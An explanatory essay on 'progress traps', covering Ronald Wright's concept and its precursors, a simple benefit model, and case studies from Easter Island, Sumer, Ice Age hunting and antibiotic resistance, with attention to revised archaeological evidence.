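# Progress traps: when a technology undermines the conditions for its own benefit

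## What a progress trap is

A progress trap is an advance that brings real gains, then damages what those gains depend on, and is hard to reverse once the damage is plain. The Canadian writer Ronald Wright popularised the phrase with *A Short History of Progress*, which he delivered as the 2004 Massey Lectures, a yearly series on Canadian public radio, and published as a book that autumn. In his most quoted example, given in Books from Scotland's notice of the British edition, Stone Age hunters who learnt to kill two mammoths instead of one had made progress, but those who learnt to kill 200 by driving a whole herd over a cliff had made too much.

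The second group of hunters wanted the same thing as the first, and each improvement in their technique helped them when they made it. But hunting on a larger scale left the herds less able to replace their losses. Easy meat allowed the population to grow, which added more hunters and eventually reduced the game. "The perfection of hunting spelled the end of hunting as a way of life," Wright wrote, in a passage quoted in SuperSummary's study guide *A Short History of Progress*. Fifteen years after the lectures, Wright (2019) defined the trap in *Can We Still Dodge the Progress Trap?* as "a chain of successes which, upon reaching a certain scale, leads to disaster", and added that people seldom see the danger before it is too late.

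The mammoth story calls for some caution as prehistory. According to the Hooper Museum's *The Mighty Have Fallen*, hunting bands were probably small, each would have needed one or two mammoths a year at most, and some scientists have portrayed the hunters as greedier than they were. The story is therefore more useful as an illustration of a progress trap than as evidence that one occurred. Wright's other examples include Sumer and Easter Island. A simpler one is a village sensibly built on good land beside a river, which paves over the land that feeds it as it grows into a city. This might have been easy to prevent, but it may be impossible to reverse because a city is hard to move.

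### The term before Wright

Ronald Wright said in *Seven Questions for Ronald Wright*, an interview with his Canadian publisher, House of Anansi, that he came up with the progress trap in the 2004 lectures. The phrase is much older. In May 1975, a newspaper in Florence, Alabama, ran an Associated Press story headlined "Brazil Caught in Jaws of Progress Trap", about a government torn between economic development and ecological health. The political scientist James David Barber used the phrase in an August 1985 newspaper column about torture.

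A worked-out version of the idea appeared in Germany in 1989, when *Der Spiegel* ran a series by the statistician Walter Krämer on medicine as a *Fortschrittsfalle*, German for progress trap. The same word appeared that year in the subtitle of *Die Krankheit des Gesundheitswesens* (S. Fischer, 1989), a book on the ills of the health system. Krämer (2002) set out the reasoning in *Hippokrates und Sisyphus*, a lecture at the University of Mainz. He argued that progress in computing mostly makes existing tasks cheaper, while progress in medicine mostly makes new treatments possible, such as transplants and open-heart surgery, and so creates demand that nobody could previously act on. Many of these treatments also keep patients alive without curing them.

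Krämer explained the result with a thought experiment. If everyone in a lecture hall with less than 500 euros on them must leave, and the limit is then lowered to 50 euros, more people stay and the average sum in their pockets falls. Medicine similarly keeps alive people who would otherwise have died, so the average survivor is sicker. Germany had more than 300 kidney patients per million inhabitants and England barely 100, which Krämer attributed to few English kidney patients reaching the age of sixty. He welcomed the extra years of life, but argued that every success adds to the cost of care, until no country can afford to give everyone the best available treatment.

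A year after the *Spiegel* series, Daniel O'Leary studied the subject at Concordia University in Montreal, under the title "The Progress Trap – Science, Humanity and Environment". He focused on behaviour more than on soil or game. On his website, *escaping the progress trap*, he argues that ingenuity creates crises that people cannot escape, partly because societies grow used to hardship and lose the motivation to prevent it. The term therefore predates Wright, who added a long historical view and the claim that one pattern links Stone Age hunters to industrial civilisation.

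### Three criteria and four phases

A pattern that runs from mammoths to dialysis machines needs some rules about what belongs in it. The most developed set comes from sustainability science. Søgaard Jørgensen, Jansen and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of the polycrisis*, started from the biologists' idea of an evolutionary trap, in which an animal prefers something that lowers its chances of surviving or reproducing. Seabirds that eat floating plastic, because they cannot tell it from plankton, are the standard case. For human societies the researchers replaced survival and reproduction with well-being, and they looked only at problems that span several continents. A phenomenon counts as a potential trap if it meets three criteria:

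1. One can describe it as having evolved from a process that was adaptive at first, meaning that it helped the people who took it up.
2. At the global level it shows signs of harming human well-being, *or* someone has hypothesised that it will.
3. It has a trapping mechanism, something that makes the harm harder to escape once the mechanism is active.

Their model of how a trap develops has four phases. In *initiation*, a social or technical innovation sets a society on a new course. In *scaling*, that course spreads around the world, and people fix the problems that are near, quick to appear and easy to monitor but leave the rest. In *masking*, harm grows but is distant, delayed or unmeasured, so few people act on it. Long supply chains and city life contribute by separating people from the places they affect. In *trapping*, the mechanism that hinders escape takes hold, and the damage becomes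 more likely to show in people's lives. The researchers illustrate the sequence with antibiotic resistance.

They found 14 traps, and how far the list can be trusted depends on how they found them. Between 2020 and 2022 they ran questionnaires, seminars and workshops at the Stockholm Resilience Centre. In the first questionnaire, 28 staff members named 61 processes that they thought were driving the present era. After four seminars on evolutionary theory, ten participants, who all co-wrote the paper, proposed traps in writing. A workshop of eight people merged the proposals into comparable groups. A second workshop of 14 people, including some who had proposed nothing, scrutinised the criteria and settled the list. Three co-authors then rated each trap using data, published research and their own cross-checked judgement. They rated 12 of the 14 as possibly already in the trapping phase.

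AI appears on the list as "technological autonomy", the risk that reliance on automation backfires if the systems become misaligned with human needs. The authors used AI and robotics as the indicator and placed the trap in phase 2 to 3, between scaling and masking, with a growing trend. Only one other trap, the loss of local social ties to digital life, was rated that low. They wrote that many impacts of AI were still largely unknown and that signs of looming failures might be masked. They also judged that technological autonomy would worsen eight of the other traps, which ties it with international division, short-termism and overconsumption for the most.

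The rating is informed opinion, and Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues present the exercise as a first step that invites scrutiny. It is also old for this field, since the workshops ended in 2022. The weakest part is the trapping mechanism they assign to AI, which they call permanence. They mean that people seldom lose a material technology altogether once they have invented it. That is true, but it applies to material technologies in general, including the bicycle. Permanence implies that AI will remain available, whereas a trap requires that people cannot stop relying on it when they want to. This second condition is called lock-in. It occurs when giving up a technology would bring greater losses than most users will accept, because equipment, institutions or lives depend on it. Anyone arguing that AI is a trap has to show lock-in separately.

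### The strict and the loose sense

None of the three criteria requires the technology to harm what made it useful, so the term "progress trap" can have a strict or a loose sense. In the strict sense, a progress trap is a technology that erodes the external conditions its benefit depends on, such as fertile soil, bacteria that a drug can still kill, skilled people or secure networks. In the loose sense, it is a technology that causes any serious harm that is hard to escape.

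A small model makes the strict sense exact. Call what the technology lets its users do its capability, and suppose that

benefit = capability × supporting condition,

where the supporting condition starts at 1 (intact) and can fall to 0 (gone). Let capability double at each step while the condition wears away, slowly at first.

**Illustration with invented numbers**

| Step | Capability | Supporting condition | Benefit |
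|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.2 | 1.6 |

When capability doubles, benefit rises only if more than half of the supporting condition survives the step. At step 2 nine-tenths of it survives, at step 3 two-thirds of what was left, and at step 4 only a third, so benefit drops by a third even though the technology has just had its largest improvement. (For small changes the rule is that the growth rate of benefit equals the growth rate of capability plus that of the condition, which is negative here. Benefit peaks when the two cancel.)

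This arithmetic reproduces several features of Wright's stories. Anyone who tracks only the benefit sees it rise through step 3, by which time 40 per cent of the supporting condition has gone. The only warning in the benefit column is that growth has slowed from 80 per cent to 33 per cent, and slower growth has many harmless explanations. At step 4, people can disagree in good faith about whether anything has gone wrong, because they are worse off than at step 3 but still better off than at the start.

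Suppose that at step 4 the users return to the capability they had at step 1. The condition is still 0.2, so their benefit is 1 × 0.2 = 0.2, a fifth of what the same capability once gave them. Wright's hunters were in the same position, since going back to killing one mammoth at a time would not have brought back the herds. This is a trap only if the condition recovers slowly or not at all, because if it recovered as soon as people eased off, they would have made a serious mistake but could undo it.

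The multiplication rests on a strong assumption that nothing can substitute for the supporting condition. If people can replace what they have used up, by piping in water from elsewhere or developing a new drug, the number in the third column can rise again. Much of the disagreement between pessimists and optimists about progress is over how often that happens.

Wright's own examples include traps in both the strict and the loose sense. In an interview with Jim Hoggan, he described farms in the American West that irrigate with fossil water, which has been underground for a very long time and hardly refills. The pumping that makes the farms prosperous also lowers the water level their prosperity depends on, so this is a trap in the strict sense. Wright compared it to eating into capital instead of living on interest. In the opening chapter of the book, extracted in YouScribe's *Short History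 Of Progress* (2010), he follows explosives from the firecracker through the high-explosive shell to the atomic bomb, and concludes that when the bang can blow up the world "we have made rather too much progress". This is a trap in the loose sense, because the danger comes from using the bombs, and building a thousand of them does not make each one work less well.

In the model, a harm in the loose sense is subtracted from the benefit and does not change the multiplication. When a technology erodes its own supporting conditions, its users will eventually feel the loss themselves, which gives them some self-interested reason to stop. They may have no such reason if the harm falls elsewhere, because the technology may keep benefiting them for as long as they use it. Coal mostly belongs to this second kind, since a power station generates much the same electricity in a warmer climate.

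### Side effects and social traps

An ordinary side effect is also a harm to subtract from a technology's benefit. A medicine that makes patients drowsy still treats the illness, and the drowsiness passes when they stop taking it. Most technologies have side effects like this, and calling them traps would make the word meaningless. A side effect becomes a trap in the loose sense when the harm is serious and lock-in keeps people from giving up the technology. It becomes a trap in the strict sense when it damages the condition that the benefit depends on, as it would if the medicine gradually stopped working for everyone because so many people took it.

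The social trap is a closer relative. In *Social Traps* (1973), John Platt described situations that work like a fish trap, in which people, organisations or whole societies set off in a direction that later proves unpleasant or lethal and see no easy way to back out. He and his colleagues at the University of Michigan took their analysis from the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who held that the immediate results of an action shape behaviour far more than the distant ones. A social trap arises when the two conflict. A person's short-term reward may lead to their own long-term loss, as with cigarettes, or each person's reward may add up to a loss for the group, as when every villager grazes one more cow on the common until the grass is gone. Platt also counted cases in which nobody acts because acting puts whoever goes first at a disadvantage, as when a mattress falls onto a busy road and thousands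 of cars queue to get round it, but no driver stops to move it.

A social trap requires neither technology nor progress, and can involve something as ordinary as cows or a mattress. A party game that Platt borrowed from Martin Shubik shows most clearly how it differs from a progress trap. The host auctions a dollar, bids rise by five cents, and the two highest bidders must both pay although only one gets the dollar. Once the bidding passes 50 cents, the host makes a profit. Once it passes a dollar, even the winner loses money, but each bidder would lose more by dropping out than by raising again. In one test with play money, the price reached four dollars. The players lost because of how they bid, while the dollar kept its value. In a strict-sense progress trap, the benefit shrinks, and this can happen even to a single owner with no rivals, such as a farmer pumping a private well.

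The two often occur together. The closest thing to a progress trap in Platt's scheme is what he called a sliding reinforcer, a reward that shrinks as people repeat the behaviour and finally turns into a punishment, while they continue out of habit or hope. His examples included drug addiction and the growing use of natural resources and electric power, which had once brought consumer goods and liberation but by 1973 was also bringing pollution. Social traps help to explain why people stay in a progress trap after they have understood it, but not why the benefit decays.

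### The charge of hindsight

An obvious objection is that the term "progress trap" can be applied to anything that has gone wrong. Every failed society had technologies that were once useful, so a historian who knows the outcome can always find a success that led to the disaster. Wright's definition is open to this objection because he says the disaster arrives at "a certain scale" but gives no way to tell in advance what that scale is.

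People use the term loosely, which makes it harder to define. O'Leary's website treats "unintended consequences", "collapse" and "escalation of commitment" as other names for a progress trap. It has also applied the critique to Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign, arguing that a staff of 60 mathematicians and analysts can blind a campaign to the obvious. In *Pandora's box of 'progress'*, a columnist for the New Zealand newspaper Times-Age warned readers, half in jest, that they would probably see signs of collapse everywhere after finishing Wright's book. The columnist also wondered about social media and loneliness.

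The three criteria rule out some of these examples. The Clinton campaign fails the third, since the next campaign can hire different people. Krämer's example of medicine meets the first because it began as a benefit, and the third because no one is going to give up dialysis. But it fails the second, which requires harm to well-being, because on Krämer's own account each patient is better off. Average health falls only because people who would have died are still alive to be counted. The lower average is therefore not evidence of a trap, though cost and rationing may still be serious problems.

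The columnist's worry about social media, by contrast, meets the criteria. It is close to a trap that Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues list, the loss of local social ties, and it can qualify on a hypothesis alone because the second criterion includes harms that are only expected. If the criterion required proof of harm, it would identify traps only after they had closed, too late to serve as a warning. But the wording also lets a sufficiently imaginative critic classify almost any successful technology as a progress trap, particularly if permanence counts as the trapping mechanism.

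The Stockholm group's list also cannot show whether successful inventions usually or rarely become progress traps, because the group asked people to suggest traps and then examined the suggestions. It did not sample technologies that had spread around the world and count how many turned out badly. Wright's book about ruined civilisations has the same limitation. He does discuss societies that lasted, and credits Egypt's long survival to a natural setting that made it live within its means, but a few contrasting cases are not enough to estimate how often traps occur.

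The strict sense guards better against hindsight because a claim that uses it can be proved wrong. Someone who calls a technology a progress trap in this sense has to name the supporting condition, say how to measure it, and show that it is falling fast enough to outweigh the gains in capability and will not readily recover. Wright's groundwater example comes close to meeting this standard. He told Hoggan that, by most predictions, much of the American West had only about another 30 years of water. Anyone with a record of well levels can check that forecast, which may prove wrong if the aquifers fall more slowly or farmers find another supply.

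## Overuse of a natural resource: the ancient cases and what archaeology now says

The easiest supporting conditions to study are stocks that regrow, such as forests, soils and herds, because one can compare how fast people use them with how fast they recover. *The Simple Economics of Easter Island* (Brander and Taylor, 1998) makes that comparison for a small Polynesian island, also called Rapa Nui, more than 3,000 kilometres off the coast of Chile. It models the islanders as predators and the island's forest and soil as their prey, and shows exactly when better tools lead to a smaller population in the long run. Wright later made the island one of his main cases, but archaeologists have since revised much of the history that Brander and Taylor set out to explain.

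### A model of people and forest

Call the stock of forest and soil S and the number of people L. The model has two equations:

dS/dt = rS(1 − S/K) − hLS

dL/dt = L(n + f·h·S)

The top line is regrowth minus harvest. Regrowth depends on r, the rate at which a small stock recovers, and on K, the largest stock the island can hold. It falls to zero as the stock, S, approaches K. Each person harvests h × S, where h is harvesting skill, so the total harvest also depends on the number of people. The bottom line is population growth. The growth rate without any harvest is n, which is negative because the population would shrink. The effect of food on births and deaths is measured by f, which is larger when food raises births or prevents deaths more strongly. The term h × S is the earlier formula for benefit, capability times supporting condition. The model adds a rule for how that condition wears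 away and recovers.

The population stops changing when n + f·h·S = 0, so the lasting stock is

S* = −n/(f·h).

The stock stops changing when regrowth equals harvest, which gives the lasting population:

L* = (r/h)(1 − S*/K).

Better tools raise h, which always lowers the lasting stock, and in the end they leave no one better fed. Extra food increases the population until births and deaths balance again, so at the steady state each person harvests h × S* = −n/f, regardless of the tools. Thomas Malthus described this mechanism in 1798.

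The lasting population is therefore total regrowth divided by a fixed amount per person, and regrowth is fastest when the stock is at half its maximum. A full forest has no room for new trees, while a nearly bare island has few trees to seed it. As long as S* is above K/2, better tools bring the stock closer to its most productive level, and the island can support more people. Once S* is below K/2, every further improvement reduces the number it can support. (Differentiating L* with respect to h gives (r/h²)(2S*/K − 1), which changes sign at exactly that point.)

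Brander and Taylor measured time in decades and used r = 0.04, K = 12,000, n = −0.1 and f = 4. They calculated h by multiplying the productivity of labour (0.00001) by the share of labour that goes into harvesting (0.4), which gives 0.000004. The lasting stock is then 0.1/(4 × 0.000004) = 6,250, and the lasting population is 10,000 × (1 − 6,250/12,000), or about 4,792. The table shows the effect of changing only the level of skill.

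| Harvesting skill (h) | Lasting stock (S*) | Lasting population (L*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000002 | 12,000 (untouched) | 0 |
| 0.000003 | 8,333 | 4,074 |
| 0.000004 (Brander and Taylor) | 6,250 | 4,792 |
| 0.000008 | 3,125 | 3,698 |
| 0.000016 | 1,563 | 2,174 |

With half the skill that Brander and Taylor assume, the islanders' population would have shrunk even in an untouched forest, so the model is not an argument against tools. Raising skill from 0.000003 to 0.000004, the figure they use, adds about 700 people to the long-run population, but doubling it from there reduces that population by nearly 1,100. The long-run population is highest, at 4,800, when skill is only 4 per cent above their figure, so on their numbers the islanders had almost nothing to gain from greater skill.

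### Why the population can overshoot

The population may climb far above its steady state before settling there. In the simulation, 40 settlers arrive in a full forest, and their number grows as long as the stock of forest and soil stays above 6,250 units. When the stock falls to that level, there are about 10,000 people. They harvest 0.000004 × 10,000 × 6,250 = 250 units a decade, while the stock regrows by only about 120. The stock therefore keeps falling, each person gets less food, and the population declines until the resource can recover. The population and the stock then rise and fall by smaller amounts until both settle.

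The size of the first swing depends heavily on r. Brander and Taylor chose a low value because the island's palm was a slow-growing type that needs 40 to 60 years to bear fruit. The most common large palms elsewhere in Polynesia fruit after seven to ten years. When the economists raised r to 0.35 to represent these faster-growing palms, the population peaked at 42,245 and settled at 41,927, a drop too small for archaeologists to detect. The model can also account for 12 "mystery islands" that Polynesians once settled but that were empty when Europeans arrived. In the model, settlers on an island with K below 6,250 run the stock down to a level that cannot sustain them and eventually die out.

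Brander and Taylor's pair of equations can produce a crash, a smooth levelling-off or an extinction, but they chose their numbers partly to reproduce Easter Island's past as scholars understood it in 1998. They called the link between a palm's age at fruiting and r "plausible but very rough". They also assumed that anyone could use the forest, without owners or rules to limit them. They defended this assumption by noting that the forest would have shrunk by at most 5 per cent in a typical lifetime, so the islanders may not have noticed, and that hardly anyone who planted a palm would have lived to benefit from it. They accepted that differences in institutions, rather than in r, might explain the contrast between islands.

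### Easter Island since 1998

In the history the simulation had to match, people settled Easter Island around the year 400. The forest was gone by about 1400, when the population peaked at perhaps 10,000. Statue carving stopped by 1500, and weapons, fortified dwellings and signs of cannibalism appeared. When Dutch ships reached the island in 1722, about 3,000 people lived there, close to the 3,800 in the simulation. The popular version, often called "ecocide", has as many as 15,000 people and a collapse in the 1600s.

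The estimated date of settlement is now some 800 years later. *Prolonged drought on Rapa Nui during the decline of megalithic monument construction* (Stein, Curtin and colleagues, 2025) gives 1200 to 1280 as the range of most recent estimates. The same equations fit badly with the later date. Starting them in 1250, with nothing else changed, gives about 2,600 people in 1722, with the population still rising and about nine-tenths of the forest and soil intact. That population size is reasonable, but the Dutch found an almost treeless island that year. Assuming more skill or faster population growth would make the crash come earlier again, but adjusting the numbers to produce a crash does not show that one happened.

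Rats may explain how a small population deforested Easter Island so quickly. The archaeologists Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo argue in *Reassessing the role of Polynesian rats (Rattus exulans)* (2025) that rats and human clearing together destroyed the forest. The rats came in the settlers' canoes, found no predators and multiplied into the millions. They ate the palm nuts, so the palms did not grow back on cleared land. Lipo also argues, in Binghamton University's *Rats played major role in Easter Island's deforestation, study reveals*, that losing the palms was not a disaster for the islanders. Palms are related to grasses and could not provide timber for canoes or houses, and the islanders grew their food on cleared land.

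If Lipo is right, the palm forest was hardly a supporting condition, and it was a mistake to combine it with the soil in a single stock S. But the geneticists whose work is the best evidence against a population collapse write that a shortage of wood for canoes eventually ended long sea voyages and left the island isolated.

*Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas* (Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues, 2024) reports the genomes of 15 islanders whose remains are in museum collections in Paris. Most of them probably lived after the supposed collapse but before the disasters of the 1860s. A severe fall in population leaves traces in the genomes of later generations, so the researchers used the 15 genomes to estimate how the island's effective population size had changed. This is the size of an idealised population that would show the same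 genetic pattern, rather than a head count. It was lowest around the time of first settlement and then rose steadily.

Since different histories can produce similar curves, the geneticists also simulated populations that suffered a second drop after settlement. The simulation that best matched the data had no second drop, and they could reject drops that left half the population or less. The ecocide account, in which 10 to 20 per cent survive, is far below that threshold. Brander and Taylor's milder decline, from 10,000 to 3,800, leaves 38 per cent and so appears to be ruled out too, although the geneticists modelled a single drop rather than a decline over four centuries. Their method cannot exclude smaller losses, and they stress that it does not show how much damage people did to the island's ecology.

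A second study from 2024, *Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis* by Davis, DiNapoli and colleagues, is weaker than the attention it received would suggest. The researchers mapped the gardens in which islanders covered the soil with stones to keep in moisture and add nutrients. They trained a computer model on gardens known from ground surveys, applied it to short-wave infrared satellite images, and found 0.76 square kilometres of rock garden, compared with about 4 to 21 in an earlier survey. They concluded that sweet potatoes from these gardens could have fed at most 3,901 people.

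The garden area does not support this conclusion. A square kilometre is 100 hectares, so 0.76 square kilometres is 76 hectares, but the estimate of how many people the gardens could feed uses 760. The smaller figure seems to be the intended one, because Archaeology's *How Many People Lived on Rapa Nui?* gives the area as 185 acres, about 75 hectares. By the same method, 76 hectares would feed roughly 390 people. About 3,000 people lived on the island in 1722, so either they got most of their food from other sources or the survey missed many gardens. Either way, the gardens it found cannot be used to calculate the largest population the island could support.

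Other specialists had already raised both possibilities. In Bower (2024), *A new study challenges the idea that Rapa Nui islanders caused an 'ecocide'*, the archaeologist Christopher Stevenson objects that the training data came from near the coast and that the map omits gardens on the slopes of the largest volcano. Sarah Sherwood and Jo Anne Van Tilburg add that islanders also farmed fertile soil without stones, and that nobody knows which gardens were in use at the same time. Hunt and Lipo, who co-wrote the garden study, have argued against the collapse for years, so the genetic evidence from a separate team deserves more weight.

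In the newest study, Stein and colleagues reconstructed past rainfall from hydrogen in plant waxes preserved in sediment from a wetland and a crater lake. A higher share of heavy hydrogen in rain generally indicates drier conditions, and the share rose sharply at both sites around 1550. The researchers estimate that annual rainfall fell by 600 to 800 millimetres and stayed low for more than a century. The island now gets about 1,100 millimetres a year. The timing of the drop is more certain than its size, because in modern records annual rainfall accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the hydrogen. The timing matters more here, because the building of stone platforms declined and a new religious and political order emerged during the drought. These changes therefore need not be signs of a society that had ruined itself.

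In Columbia Climate School's *What Really Happened on Easter Island?* (2025), Redmond Stein, who led the drought study, describes deforestation as a major ecological change and says it remains unclear how the drought affected people. Researchers also disagree about whether the population declined. *Ecology of the collapse of Rapa Nui society* (2020) uses radiocarbon dates as a guide to population and finds declines lasting several generations, which it links to climate and palm cover. *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience* (2021) reaches the opposite conclusion from the same general kind of evidence. The genomes are consistent with a modest decline, but hardly with the catastrophe that made the island famous.

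The population collapsed later, after slave traders from Peru took about a third of the islanders in the 1860s and a smallpox epidemic followed, leaving about 110 people. As an example of a progress trap, Easter Island therefore has a badly damaged environment but no self-inflicted population crash. The islanders also partly made up for the loss of the forest with stone-covered gardens, which kept poor soil productive.

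### Salt in the fields of Sumer

Sumer, in what is now southern Iraq, fits the strict sense of a progress trap better than Easter Island does, at least in principle. Irrigation made farming possible on a dry plain, but it also raised the water table. The groundwater carried dissolved salt towards the surface, where the water evaporated and left the salt behind. More irrigation therefore produced more food in the short run but made the soil poorer later. *Salt and silt in ancient Mesopotamian agriculture* (Jacobsen and Adams, 1958) argued that growing salinity and silt build-up contributed to the breakup of past civilisations.

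Most of the evidence for this comes from ancient written records. Barley, which tolerates salt better, replaced wheat as the main crop in parts of the plain. Yields also appear to have fallen. Texts from the city of Girsu imply about 2,537 litres of grain per hectare around 2400 BC and 1,460 around 2100 BC, a drop of more than 40 per cent. At Larsa, the average was around 897 by about 1700 BC. Brander and Taylor cite a later estimate by Robert Adams that yields halved over some 300 years even though farmers sowed about twice as much seed on the same area.

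The last of these yields comes from a different city, so part of the apparent decline may reflect differences between places. Farmers can also change crops because of taste, taxes or labour, so the switch to barley is consistent with rising salinity but does not prove it. In *Salt, Seed, and Yields in Sumerian Agriculture*, Powell (1985) directly challenged the theory that salinity grew steadily worse. Michal Artzy and a colleague published a defence of the theory in 1988, and Paul Halstead returned to the problem of measuring Sumerian agriculture in 1990.

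It is ordinary soil chemistry that irrigation can salt a field. The dispute is about whether salt built up steadily enough to bring down states. Brander and Taylor report that by about AD 1200 people occupied only 5 or 6 per cent of the area they had once occupied in Mesopotamia, and they consider farming practices the dominant cause because rainfall shows no long-term trend. But this was some 3,000 years after the Sumerian yields in question, and many empires rose and fell in between, so the state of the land by then is weak evidence for why the early cities declined.

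Even if the salt theory is entirely correct, the damage took centuries to develop. Barley let farmers keep using land that had become too salty for wheat. It made up for some of their losses but did nothing to stop the salt, so it could have both eased the problem and prolonged it.

### Hunting and the large animals of the Ice Age

Wright's example of the mammoth hunters is part of a larger dispute about why so many big animals disappeared in the millennia around the end of the last Ice Age. The main evidence for hunting is that many species in Australia and the Americas vanished after people arrived, although their ancestors had survived earlier swings in climate. Large animals also breed slowly, so hunters could exceed the number of births without killing many each year. The economist Vernon Smith used this reasoning in a formal model of Ice Age extinctions in 1975.

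The argument for climate is that the North American extinctions came during rapid warming, which changed the vegetation these animals ate. For most of the extinct species, archaeologists have found few sites with clear evidence that people killed them. Hunting and warming do more harm together, because a population that has lost much of its habitat can withstand less hunting. The causes may also differ between continents.

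Islands that people reached long after the Ice Age help to separate the effects of hunting from those of the Ice Age's end. Polynesians settled New Zealand around AD 1000 or somewhat later, according to Brander and Taylor, and hunted the moa, flightless birds that could stand ten feet tall. The larger species may have survived for as little as 200 years after people arrived. The end of the Ice Age can't explain their extinction, so small groups of people with stone tools can evidently wipe out large animals.

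Extinction does not always follow quickly when people arrive. *Patterns of late Holocene and historical extinctions on Madagascar* (2025) finds strong evidence that hunters and foragers lived in the island's driest region for thousands of years before Madagascar's large-animal populations collapsed about 1,100 years ago. The paper rejects hunting as a sufficient explanation for the collapse, both there and in the wetter regions. In the driest region, several kinds of evidence support a drying climate as the explanation instead.

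In Brander and Taylor's equations, the resource never falls quite to zero, because the people who depend on it die off first. But if plants, fish or smaller game keep the number of hunters above r/h, the hunters kill animals faster than the herd can replace them, whatever its size, and the species disappears. The same foods that make this extinction possible also soften the loss for the hunters.

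This weakens the mammoth as an example of a trap for people, even if hunting did kill the last mammoths. Losing a major source of meat hurt people, but it is much harder to establish whether their numbers fell as a result. On New Zealand's South Island, where the record is far more recent, archaeologists still disagree about whether the human population declined or only stopped growing as the moa vanished.

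### The problem of choosing societies that fell

Wright built his argument around four societies that he thought had destroyed themselves: Sumer, Rome, the Maya and Easter Island. Better archaeology of these four cannot show whether overusing a resource makes collapse more likely, because that requires a comparison with societies that survived. Suppose that 80 out of 100 societies clear most of their forests and that ten eventually collapse, including eight of those that cleared. A historian who studies only the ten will find that eight had cleared their forests and may blame the clearance, but 72 of the 90 survivors, also 80 per cent, had done the same. In this invented example, forest clearance does not predict collapse.

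Wright explains Egypt's survival by the Nile's yearly silt and China's by unusually deep topsoil. He may well be right, but most societies that last have some natural advantage, and a historian who looks for one after the fact will usually find it. A proper test of the theory would measure how fast resources regrew and how fast people used them in many societies, before checking which of those societies had fallen.

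Polynesia comes closer to such a test, because related peoples took similar crops and tools to many different islands. Brander and Taylor note that they nearly always altered the environment dramatically, but the populations of the major islands did not obviously crash. This suggests that environmental damage alone predicts collapse poorly and that the speed of recovery matters. But Easter Island's own crash is now in doubt, so the contrast the model explained between it and the other islands may not have existed.

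The Chaco Anasazi, who built large settlements in what is now the south-western United States, stopped building their "great houses" when a dry period began in 1134, although they had come through earlier droughts that were just as severe. The anthropologist Joseph Tainter concluded that population growth had by then used up the society's margin for bad years. This is an inference, but the earlier droughts provide a rough control within the same society. Among Wright's cases, the Maya come closest to this pattern. Brander and Taylor cite estimates of about 200 people per square kilometre at the peak, along with evidence of deforestation and soil erosion, but they also report that natural drying contributed and that its share remains unresolved.

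The clearest case of overuse that Brander and Taylor mention is modern. Canada closed the Newfoundland cod fishery in 1992, when stocks had fallen to less than 5 per cent of their 1960 level. There were records of the stock itself, so nobody had to infer its decline from pollen or old tax records. The case is evidence that people can run down a renewable resource on which their livelihoods depend, even in a rich country with modern science, but it does not establish that this is the usual outcome. In her historical work, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that some communities had created rules that protected a shared resource while others went on destroying theirs. On Brander and Taylor's reading of her work, the most helpful condition is that the users agree, correctly, on what is causing the damage.

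## Resistance: how antibiotics and pesticides lose their effect through use

Antibiotics, the drugs that kill bacteria or stop them growing, depend on bacteria being susceptible to them, and their use unintentionally reduces that susceptibility. The treatment that cures one patient also removes susceptible bacteria and leaves resistant ones with less competition, so the drug becomes slightly less likely to work for someone else. This happens even when doctors treat only people who need the drug. Antibiotic resistance fits the strict sense of a progress trap more closely than the depletion of soil or game does, because the same act produces both the benefit and the loss of effectiveness.

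### How a resistant strain takes over

When bacteria copy their DNA to divide, an occasional error changes the protein that a drug attacks, or helps the cell pump the drug out or break it down. Without the drug, the change gives the cell no advantage and often slows its growth a little, so such cells stay rare. When an antibiotic kills the neighbouring cells, the survivor's descendants get the food and space. Patients pass the resistant bacteria on by touch, coughs or dirty water to people who may never have taken the drug.

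Suppose one bacterium in a million is resistant. Each round of treatment kills 90 per cent of the susceptible bacteria and none of the resistant ones, and both kinds then regrow at the same rate until the population returns to its old size. The ratio of resistant to susceptible bacteria therefore rises tenfold with every round.

**Illustration with invented numbers**

| Rounds of treatment | Resistant share of the population |
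|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 3 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 1% |
| 5 | 9% |
| 6 | 50% |
| 7 | 91% |
| 8 | 99% |

For four rounds, the drug's effect hardly seems to change. It kills 89 per cent of all the bacteria in the fifth round, but 45 per cent in the seventh and only 8 per cent in the eighth. In general, the resistant strain makes up half the population after ln(1,000,000)/ln(a) rounds, where a is its advantage per round. If the drug killed only half of the susceptible bacteria each time, a would be 2, and the strain would need 20 rounds instead of six.

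Resistance declines much more slowly than it spreads. Suppose people stop using the drug, and the slower growth of resistant bacteria lowers their ratio to susceptible bacteria by 10 per cent in each period the length of one round. The resistant share then takes 44 periods to fall from a half to 1 per cent, and 131 to return to one in a million. Resistant bacteria can also acquire further mutations that restore their growth rate, and selection then no longer reduces their share.

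A strain can also acquire resistance genes from other bacteria. Many of these genes sit on plasmids, small rings of DNA that one bacterium can copy into another, sometimes of a different species. In 2015 researchers in China reported a plasmid gene called *mcr-1*, which protects bacteria from colistin, a drug that doctors reserve for infections few other drugs can treat. They found it in *E. coli* from pigs, raw meat and hospital patients. Chinese farmers had been adding colistin to pig feed to make the animals grow faster.

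Each course of antibiotics also affects bacteria that did not cause the illness. In CIDRAP's *We must address the market challenges behind microbiome-sparing antibiotics*, Henry Skinner, who heads a fund that invests in antibiotic companies, describes a Swedish study of nearly 15,000 adults. People who had taken one course of clindamycin in the previous year had on average 47 fewer detectable species of gut bacteria, and some effects were still visible after eight years. People who need antibiotics may differ in other ways, so the study shows only an association, but it suggests that a single prescription exposes many unrelated bacteria to selection for resistance.

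### What resistance costs in lives

The most complete estimates of deaths from antibiotic resistance come from the Global Burden of Disease project, which models deaths by cause in 204 countries and territories. *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 1.14 million fewer people would have died in 2021 if every resistant infection had instead responded to drugs, and 4.71 million fewer if those infections had never happened. About three-quarters of the 4.71 million would therefore have died even if their infections had responded to drugs, so the smaller figure is the better measure of the harm done by resistance.

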